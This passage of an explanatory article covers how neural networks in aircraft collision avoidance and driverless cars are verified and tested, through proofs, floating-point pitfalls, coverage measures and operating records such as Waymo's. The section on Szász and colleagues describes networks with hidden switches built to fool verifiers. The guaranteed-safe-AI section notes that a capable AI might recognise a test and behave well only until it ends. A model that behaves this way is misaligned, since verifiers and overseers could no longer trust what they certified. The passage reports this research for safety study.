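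In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so a tiny change of position there makes the input jump from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. A person writing steering code would know that −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, but this fact is not built into the network's structure.

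The method also proved that no path leads to a collision when the drone's speed is limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners usually cruise, and the original networks had a collision between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof also applies only to the system with rounded inputs. Engineers could add the rounding to the real system so that the proof would cover it, and Bak and Tran note that the system would then behave like a large lookup table. Developers had introduced the networks to replace such a table, although this one would not need to be stored.

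Random testing found such collisions much less efficiently. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, about one collision occurred in every 14 batches. Nearly all the collisions at the same altitude involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. The fastest drone in any of them flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 882 feet per second.

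These figures also show that the collisions are rare. They can't be converted into an accident rate, because the encounters were drawn evenly rather than from realistic traffic. The networks were an early research version. Bak and Tran also did not run the same encounters with the original table, so it remains unclear which collisions the compression caused and which would also have happened with the table. They did show that the proved properties were not enough to rule out collisions. Researchers had verified these networks for five years as a standard benchmark, yet the complete system could still steer a drone into another aircraft.

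### Exact proofs and inexact computers

Most verifiers treat the network as a formula over real numbers. The computer in the vehicle rounds after nearly every operation, so it calculates something slightly different. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, `x/(1 + |x|)`, a function that some networks use. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as `x` increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a number three millionths larger. A correct proof that the function never decreases may therefore not hold for the program that runs in the vehicle.

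The order of operations also affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down. If it subtracts first and adds the 1 last, the result is 1. A network adds up long lists of products, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. The same weights and input can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines.

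*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that these differences can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard trained two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photos, and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming. For each classifier, they chose 32 images around which MIPVerify had declared the network robust. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then used the verifier to find the alteration that came closest to changing the network's answer, and adjusted small patches of pixels by tiny random amounts until the running network changed its answer.

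They tried this with five standard ways of computing the same network, which made 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an image inside the supposedly safe region that the network classified differently. The fastest method, which also rounds the most, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN, which is sound in theory but incomplete, did better here because its bounds are loose. It could prove robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it avoided MIPVerify's false proofs. But Jia and Rinard could still construct a network for which CROWN's proof was false. In that network, a unit that should never switch on was close enough to its threshold that rounding errors could activate it.

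### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid a switch in a network. Their simplest switch is a unit that calculates `ω + 1 − ω`, where `ω` is 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected this unit to a classifier of handwritten digits so that one of the two results made the classifier give wrong answers. It classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network's exact formula, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as a computer runs it.

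Other switches depended on the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor, one network with such a switch had the normal 98.11% accuracy when it processed ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

The team then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. The results were:

| Hidden switch | Configurations misled |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
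| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight computing environments the team tried, so no one has yet shown that missing it matters in practice. The precision switch is a more practical threat. A company might buy a trained network, verify it in 64-bit arithmetic and install it on a 32-bit computer, where it would behave completely differently. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder order switch to luck, because theory does not guarantee them.

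Without an attacker, rounding is usually a much smaller problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false proofs about three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic and found them only for regions with a radius of about two millionths or less. The usual radii for these classifiers are between 0.14 and 0.3, and at those radii his search found no false proofs for ordinary test images. Lower precision makes the problem worse, with false proofs appearing at radii of up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic.

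The verifier Murray used in these experiments came with a formal proof that it never issues a false certificate for a network that calculates in exact arithmetic. He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verifier certified it as robust around 9,549 of the 10,000. At least 24 of these certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates on the two other classifiers.

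### The price of accounting for rounding

One remedy is to make the verifier reproduce the computer's arithmetic exactly. If the computer always adds in the same order, and the verifier uses that order and the same precision, interval bounds are sound in practice too. Szász and colleagues consider this the most promising direction, though they have not built such a verifier. Building one requires knowing every relevant detail of the hardware and software, and a new chip or an updated library may invalidate the proof. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, which the team suspects is NP-hard.

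Engineers can also redesign the network so that rounding no longer matters. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, the computer can remove any rounding error by moving each result to the nearest multiple. But researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust. Verifying the network's C code directly would also account for rounding, but the software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested are not yet reliable enough for this.

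Murray's repair adds a safety margin to a simple test. The test uses a Lipschitz constant `L`, which limits how fast the gap between the network's top score and any other score can shrink as the input changes. The network's answer can't change within a distance `ε` if

`gap > L × ε`

With a gap of 2 and an `L` of 5, for instance, no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the answer. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within that distance, and requires the gap to be larger by at least that much:

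`gap > L × ε + allowance for rounding`

The new test rejected every false proof he had found, and it takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. However, it fails to certify some images that are safe. Murray reports that this loss was small for all his networks except the one for small colour photos, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of it. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its proofs on most of the networks in 32-bit arithmetic and took more than ten times as long.

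Murray covers only classifiers with fully connected layers and simple functions such as ReLU. His program is not verified, although a proof assistant checked the theory behind it. Rounding now looks like a manageable engineering problem for such networks. But the property proved is still local robustness, so handling rounding better doesn't help with images that nobody has collected.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

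Some researchers want to use proof for AI systems far more general than a collision-avoidance network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers of sufficiently powerful or risky systems should have to show that those systems are safe, to a standard at least as strict as the one for other critical infrastructure. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

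The argument for proof is that testing can miss failures. An attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers did not try, and a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. A proof that covers every input would rule out both, at least within the model.

The braking rule for robots is a small example of the proposal. Its world model consists of speeds, distances and braking rates, its specification is that the robot never hits the obstacle, and its verifier is a theorem prover. The dispute is about how far this approach can be extended. One proposed application is a machine that makes DNA, with a proof that the risk from anything it produces stays below some limit.

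Critics object most strongly to the world model. To prove that a new piece of DNA is harmless, somebody would need to predict what it does in a human body, and biologists can't do that. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need data about the particular body to start from. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds put the missing knowledge at "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Critics also point out that no maker of self-driving cars has a proof that its cars won't crash, despite strong commercial reasons to want one.

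Critics also object to the specification. Somebody would have to define "harm" precisely enough for a proof, and the definition would have to cover cases such as a genuine photo that misleads people because it appears out of context. Defining "pedestrian" raised the same problem, but people also disagree about what harm is. Critics add that a proof describes a particular machine, and a buyer can't easily confirm that their machine matches it. The networks with hidden switches are a small example, because their behaviour differed even though the installed weights were identical to the verified ones.

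In several published replies, defenders of the approach say that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems from the start so that proofs are possible. This has worked for flight-control software, but it helps less with perception, where the task itself is hard however engineers write the program.

The defenders' reply about world models is that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers have used them to build reliable models of materials, fluids and circuits. That is true, but knowing the laws for atoms doesn't enable anyone to calculate what a virus will do to a person. A stronger reply is that the proposal allows the world model to be uncertain, so a proof could show that the probability of harm is below a limit even if nobody can predict exactly what will happen. Critics respond that such a figure is an estimate,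 because it is only as good as the probabilities in the model. Both sides could accept that, but they disagree about whether a bound proved from estimated probabilities deserves much more confidence than a good set of tests. Brian Cantwell Smith's argument about models suggests that it does only where people have strong independent reasons to trust the model.

The defenders also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and recent work supports this. Murray developed his theory and its machine-checked proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, though he still had to check for himself that the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems meant what he intended. Easier proofs help with the verifier's part of the proposal, which critics doubted least. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but says that this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

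## What test coverage means for code and for networks

Developers who can't prove a program safe, or who don't trust the model behind the proof, can still test it. A test runs the real software on the real processor, rounding errors included, but it checks only one input. Developers therefore need to know how much their tests have left out, and for ordinary code they usually measure coverage.

### Statements, branches and conditions

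Suppose a cockpit display should show nearby traffic if an intruder is near and closing, or if the pilot requests it:

```
show = false
if (near and closing) or request:
    show = true
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. One test with an intruder that is near and closing runs every statement. Branch coverage also counts the outcomes of each decision, so it needs a second test in which the display stays off, such as one with no intruder and no request. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`.

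Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For every condition, there must be two tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different outcomes. The three conditions here have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Near | Closing | Request | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
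| 1 | yes | yes | no | on |
| 2 | no | yes | no | off |
| 3 | yes | no | no | off |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "near", tests 1 and 3 only in "closing", and tests 3 and 4 only in "request". If the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`, the display would wrongly come on in test 2.

The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. According to LDRA, a maker of testing tools, a decision with `n` conditions needs at least `n + 1` tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

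### What full coverage shows

Aviation engineers write tests from the requirements, not just to raise the coverage figure. They run the tests on a copy of the program with extra calls that record which parts run. If the tests never reach some piece of code, the remedies LDRA lists include adding a test, changing a requirement and deleting code that serves no purpose. According to the FAA, this coverage analysis measures how complete the requirements-based tests are and helps to show that the software has no unintended functions.

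Tests of safety-critical airliner software have to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey called this difficult and exorbitantly expensive. NASA also requires full MC/DC for safety-critical components, so that no code controlling a hazardous operation goes untested.

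Full coverage shows that the tests have exercised all the logic, but the logic may still be wrong. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes `near and (closing or request)`. The display now responds to the pilot's request only when an intruder is near. All four tests in the table still pass, because the only one with a request also has an intruder nearby, and they still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. A test with a request and no intruder nearby would expose the mistake, but developers who rely on the coverage figure have no reason to add one, because coverage is already 100%.

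Coverage also can't reveal a missing requirement. Chen explains that under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, every requirement has tests and every test traces back to a requirement. If nobody wrote a requirement for a situation, there will be no test for it and probably no code either, so no unexecuted code will show the gap. The delivery robot's braking code has a single decision with a single condition. Two tests, one in which the robot accelerates and one in which it brakes, give full coverage by every measure above, even if neither takes place on ice.

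### One test can cover all of a network's code

In hand-written code, different situations usually lead to different lines, so a record of which lines ran says something about which situations the tests included. A trained network handles every situation with the same few lines:

```
for each unit in the layer:
    z = bias + sum of (weight * input)
    if z > 0: output = z
    else:     output = 0
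```

An ACAS Xu network goes through this loop for each of its 300 ReLU units, wherever the intruder is. A single encounter will almost always turn some units on and leave others off, so it covers both branches. The only decision has one condition, so the same encounter also gives full MC/DC.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks, including three that steer a car from camera images. For most of the networks, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues count this among the reasons existing software standards don't fit networks.

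The ordinary measures are still useful for the code around a network. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan ran a conventional code analyser on YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects. They found many places where the program releases memory without checking whether this is valid, which could lead it to load wrong but plausible weights. Engineers can find and fix these faults in the C code like any others.

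### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron, or unit, counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

`neuron coverage = units above the threshold in at least one test / all units`

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before measuring coverage. In their small example, four of a network's six units have outputs above 0, so coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0. Only one is above 0.75, so coverage is 17% with that threshold.

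The measure is based on the idea that different units respond to different features of the input, so a test suite that activates more units tests more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues found some evidence for this in a network that reads handwritten digits. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 active units in common, out of about 84 active for each image, while two images of different digits had only 46 in common.

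Their program, DeepXplore, uses neuron coverage to generate tests:

```
start with an image on which several networks agree
repeat until the networks disagree:
   work out how changing each pixel would
      (a) make one network less sure of the shared answer
          while the others stay sure
      (b) raise the output of a unit not yet covered
   change the image a little in that direction,
      within limits such as "only make it lighter or darker"
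keep the image as a test
```

The calculation resembles training, except that the program adjusts the image instead of the weights. Nobody has to label the new images, because if one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. The method can't detect a mistake that all the networks make. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left in a road scene but turned right, into the guard rail, when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly.

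DeepXplore found thousands of such disagreements, but that doesn't prove that neuron coverage is a good measure of testing. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random road images covered only 2.5–3.9% of the units in the three driving networks, which suggests that the measure is demanding. But starting from 12 images, DeepXplore took about ten seconds to reach 100% coverage of each driving network, excluding the fully connected layers, where some units were very hard to activate. It normally used a threshold of 0. Even with full coverage, most people probably wouldn't trust a car whose steering had been tested only on variations of 12 road scenes.

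Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Across the eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues studied, the original test images covered an average of 86% of units at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75. *DeepGauge* (2018) points out that the outputs of different units are distributed very differently, so one threshold can't suit them all.

DeepGauge introduced finer measures of coverage. One, k-multisection coverage, takes the range of outputs that each unit produced during training, divides it into `k` equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a unit's outputs ran from 0 to 10 and `k` is 5, a test that produces 3.1 covers the section from 2 to 4. Another measure counts outputs that fall outside the training range. Surprise coverage, from a different team, measures how far each test's pattern of unit outputs is from the patterns for the training data, divides these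 distances into bands and counts how many the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also evaluates a version of MC/DC for networks.

### Do higher scores find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage makes a test suite better. They used eight networks: four for handwritten digits, two for small colour photos and two for steering. They built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, starting every suite with equal numbers from each class.

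They then altered the images with two standard attack algorithms, which look for small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They added a term to these algorithms that rewards more even activity across the units, which raises neuron coverage. By varying its weight, they obtained test suites with different levels of coverage. They counted each successful attack as a detected defect and calculated the correlation between coverage and the success rate.

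Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 comparisons. Only two showed a strong positive correlation, both from the same network under the same attack, and 33 showed a negative one. Attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images without the extra term, and on 35% with the term at its highest weight. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images and with predictions that favoured a few classes.

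These results are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. They are weaker evidence about tests people collect in the real world, because all the suites consisted of altered images and a "defect" meant a successful attack. Some of the decline is unsurprising, since the program had to pursue two goals at once. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and don't claim that the measure is useless.

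*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier experiments probably found faults because their programs were searching for attacks, not because coverage was high. Yan, Tao and colleagues tested this more directly in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), and found that programs guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than programs that followed the gradient towards a wrong answer.

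Yang, Shi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), but one of their results favoured coverage. Retraining a network on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided programs had found, so coverage-guided search seems to find some faults that the more efficient gradient-based attacks miss.

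The most ambitious recent measure, Neural Coverage, dates from 2023 and uses no thresholds. It measures how widely the outputs of each layer's units vary, and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that Neural Coverage lacks properties that any coverage measure needs.

One requirement for a coverage score is that adding tests should never lower it, but a score based on variance can fall. Suppose two tests make a unit output +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the suite. Neural Coverage avoids this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, because the program keeps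 all four tests, and 100 if +10 and −10 come first. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues also question how researchers evaluate such measures. A test suite made up entirely of rare and difficult cases may find many faults while covering little of what a network normally does, so coverage and fault-finding are different things. They recommend checking measures against many kinds of fault, including ones planted on purpose. In a small experiment, they planted a typical developer's mistake in each of 101 copies of an image classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 copies. Images altered slightly, without changing the original network's answers, exposed 46, although the 2023 study had assumed that such images make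 a weaker test suite.

Nearly ten years after DeepXplore, no measure of a network's internal activity has the standing that MC/DC has for code. One likely reason is that, unlike a condition in a program, a unit in a network has no distinct role. The condition "closing", for example, is part of a requirement, and a test can show what it contributes. Even if one unit responded to pedestrians and another to darkness, tests with a pedestrian by day and an empty road at night would cover both units without including a pedestrian at night.

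### How many inputs there are

Developers can also measure how much of a network's input the tests cover, without looking inside the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that testing gives more assurance when developers use these measures alongside structural ones.

For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, it is possible to try a grid of cases covering the whole range. If each input takes 40 values, the number of cases is

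`40 × 40 × 40 × 40 × 40 = 102,400,000`

Testing forty values for each of an ACAS network's five inputs takes about 102 million cases, which a computer would finish in about 17 minutes at 100,000 cases per second. Researchers have checked these networks on much finer grids, but any grid leaves gaps between the tested points. Forty values for a distance of up to 60,760 feet are about 1,560 feet apart, roughly three times the horizontal distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

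A greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels gives a network 10,000 inputs, each with 256 possible values. There are therefore 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 24,083 digits. A billion test images would cover a negligible share of them.

Almost all of these images are meaningless noise that a landing system will never see, but leaving them out doesn't help much. If each pixel in one photo of a runway may stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions of the photo, a number with 4,772 digits. All of them look like the same runway to a person.

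### Dividing the world into conditions

Developers count kinds of situation because nobody can count images one by one. They divide up the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A delivery company might list four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five types of road and three speed ranges. That makes 180 combinations, and the company can count its examples of each.

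A set of images can include many examples of each condition but very few of some combinations. As an invented example, suppose the company has 100,000 images, of which 2% show snow, 10% were taken at night and 5% show unpaved roads. If these conditions occur independently, only about ten images show an unpaved road in snow at night. If the network failed on all ten, its accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

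Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as snow with night and snow with an unpaved road. There are 405 such pairs, and because each test covers 45 of them, fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include them all. These tests may still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

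Developers also learn less from testing a network on one example per combination than from testing code once per branch. Testers of ordinary software often assume that inputs of the same kind behave alike, so they can test one in place of the rest. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) notes that this assumption fails for networks, because a tiny change to an image can change the answer. The road scene that DeepXplore darkened probably belonged to the same combination of conditions before and after the change. Developers therefore need many varied examples of each combination, and there is no formula for how many are enough.

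### Keeping the test data separate

A network may do well on its training examples because it has more or less memorised them, so developers need to test it on examples it hasn't seen. Pei and colleagues describe the common practice of randomly splitting one dataset into a training set and a test set.

Randomly dividing video frames between training and test sets works badly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s moves one metre between frames. If a developer puts a random fifth of the frames in the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have at least one near-copy in the training data, so the test mostly measures how well the network has memorised those drives.

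Assigning each drive entirely to either the training set or the test set is better. Holding back whole towns or seasons for testing is better still if the network must work in new ones. The test set also loses its independence if developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on that set, even if they never train on it.

The ACAS Xu networks are an exception, because the table they learned from is also their specification. A network that has memorised the table meets its specification, at least at the grid points.

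### Conditions that nobody listed

Data coverage is the fraction of listed combinations of conditions that have enough examples. A condition that nobody listed does not affect this fraction.

Suppose a company lists clear weather, rain and fog, each by day and by night. It collects plenty of images for all six combinations and reports 100% coverage. Then someone notices that snow is missing. Adding snow by day and by night makes eight combinations, of which six have images, so coverage drops to 75%. The images, the network and the risk of an accident in snow have not changed.

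Developers easily remember to list snow, but they can miss unusual combinations of conditions. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla on autopilot that drove into a trailer it had failed to recognise, which was blamed on the trailer's white colour, its high ride height and the bright sky behind it. Before the accident, a careful developer might have listed trucks and bright skies and collected thousands of examples of each, but would have been much less likely to think of a high white trailer against a bright sky.

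Software can help people find some conditions they overlooked. Input Domain Coverage uses a second network to compress images into a short list of features, then counts the combinations of those features that the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with fault detection. However, the second network learns its features from existing images, so if none of them shows snow, it is unlikely to learn a feature for snow.

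Hand-written code has the same weakness, since MC/DC doesn't cover a condition that the programmer never wrote. In both cases, developers may learn of the missing condition only when a vehicle meets it on the road or in the air, which is one reason they also collect evidence from operation.

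## What failure-free miles and hours can show

A long operating record without failures is evidence that a system is reliable, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a delivery robot completes `n` trips without a crash, and each trip has the same unknown probability `p` of ending in one. The probability of a perfect record is then `(1 − p)ⁿ`. To find the highest plausible value of `p`, set this probability to 5%:

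```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n * ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3
p = about 3/n          (for small p, ln(1 - p) is about -p)
```

After 1,000 trips without a crash, the crash rate is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, the robot would complete 1,000 trips without a crash less than 5% of the time. The same formula, 3 divided by the number of trips, also works for hours or miles. If there is one crash, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the robot needs 58% more trips to support the same claim.

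The British flight-plan system handled more than 15 million plans before one of them stopped it in 2023. By this rule, the rate of such failures was below one in five million plans, and the 2023 failure is consistent with that. The rule only puts an upper bound on how often a system fails, and a single failure can still affect 700,000 passengers.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers design critical functions such as flight control to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose this target as a model for AI. Showing through operation alone that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 342 years for a thousand.

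Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

In 1993, two papers explained why software engineers can't avoid such numbers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the obvious alternatives. One was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, but they found that this still takes far too much testing.

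Another approach was to run several separately written programs side by side. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs can fail together. Engineers would again need billions of hours of testing to show that joint failures are rare enough.

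In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that someone who starts with no particular opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for `t` hours without failing, should give it about an even chance of surviving another `t` hours. A thousand hours of failure-free testing therefore supports some confidence about the next thousand, but very little about the next billion.

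These limits are the same for hand-written code and trained networks, because the formula contains only the number of trials and the number of failures.

### What other evidence can add

Engineers rarely start with no opinion, and a proof or a careful review can make a large difference. Suppose such evidence leaves them 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, with a 1% chance that it has one that causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average. If the program then runs for 10,000 hours without failing, they can practically rule that fault out, because it would have had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying hidden that long.

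The test would almost certainly miss a fault that causes a failure once in ten million hours. But a 1% chance of such a fault gives an expected failure rate of one in a billion hours, which is the aviation target. More frequent faults that the test could still miss are a bigger problem. It would probably miss one that causes a failure every 100,000 hours, and a 1% chance of that fault gives an expected rate about 90 times the target.

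Most of the confidence in this example comes from the initial 99%, which 10,000 hours of operation can't check. A proof justifies that figure only if the specification is right, and Bursuc and colleagues found faults in about a quarter of the specifications they inspected. The figure is usually harder to justify for trained networks, because reviewers can't trace weights to requirements, and the proofs about single ACAS Xu advisories did not rule out collisions.

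The record of similar software can also count as evidence. Levy and Perl repeat a claim that investigators have never attributed a commercial air crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The claim relies on a narrow meaning of "failure" that excludes crashes caused by software working as specified. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its specification when it pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

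### What the formula takes for granted

The rule of three applies only if future operation resembles the past. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that its navigation software worked on Ariane 4, but not that it would work on Ariane 5. Simulators can accumulate hours much faster than vehicles, but those hours are evidence only to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

The trials also have to be independent. A robot that makes 1,000 trips down the same empty corridor has in effect repeated one test, so its developers can't use 1,000 as the number of trials in the formula. Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout, which is difficult for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

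### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from the 220.6 million it had reported in March.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
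| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

The comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes, not crashes, for both groups. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the other group's rate of crashes would in this case make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

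The differences are too large to be due to chance. The serious-injury figures correspond to about three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Even the 95% upper limit for three crashes is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

The human injury rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo did much better at intersections (15 injury crashes against an expected 404) than in front-to-rear collisions (88 against 169).

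Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the government, and other researchers can download the data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the total was 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

Waymo acknowledges several limits. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a separate rate for sober, attentive ones. To match police data, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to them.

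The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it's a poor comparison for city taxis.

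Waymo combines the miles of many software releases because each release alone has too few. At the spring 2026 pace of about 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo would need about four weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that a new release's rate of such crashes was below the human benchmark. Showing that its death rate was below the national rate would take about 16 months of driving with the same release without a death. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety process to decide whether a release is ready before deploying it.

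### The school-bus fault

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. When NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened an investigation in October, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

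Waymo explained this in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

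The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations but no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

According to Waymo, this fault appeared only with the August release, so the 100 million miles driven by July could not have revealed it. The crash statistics would not have revealed it afterwards either, because there were no collisions.

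CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district knew of 20 violations by 5 December, at least one of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

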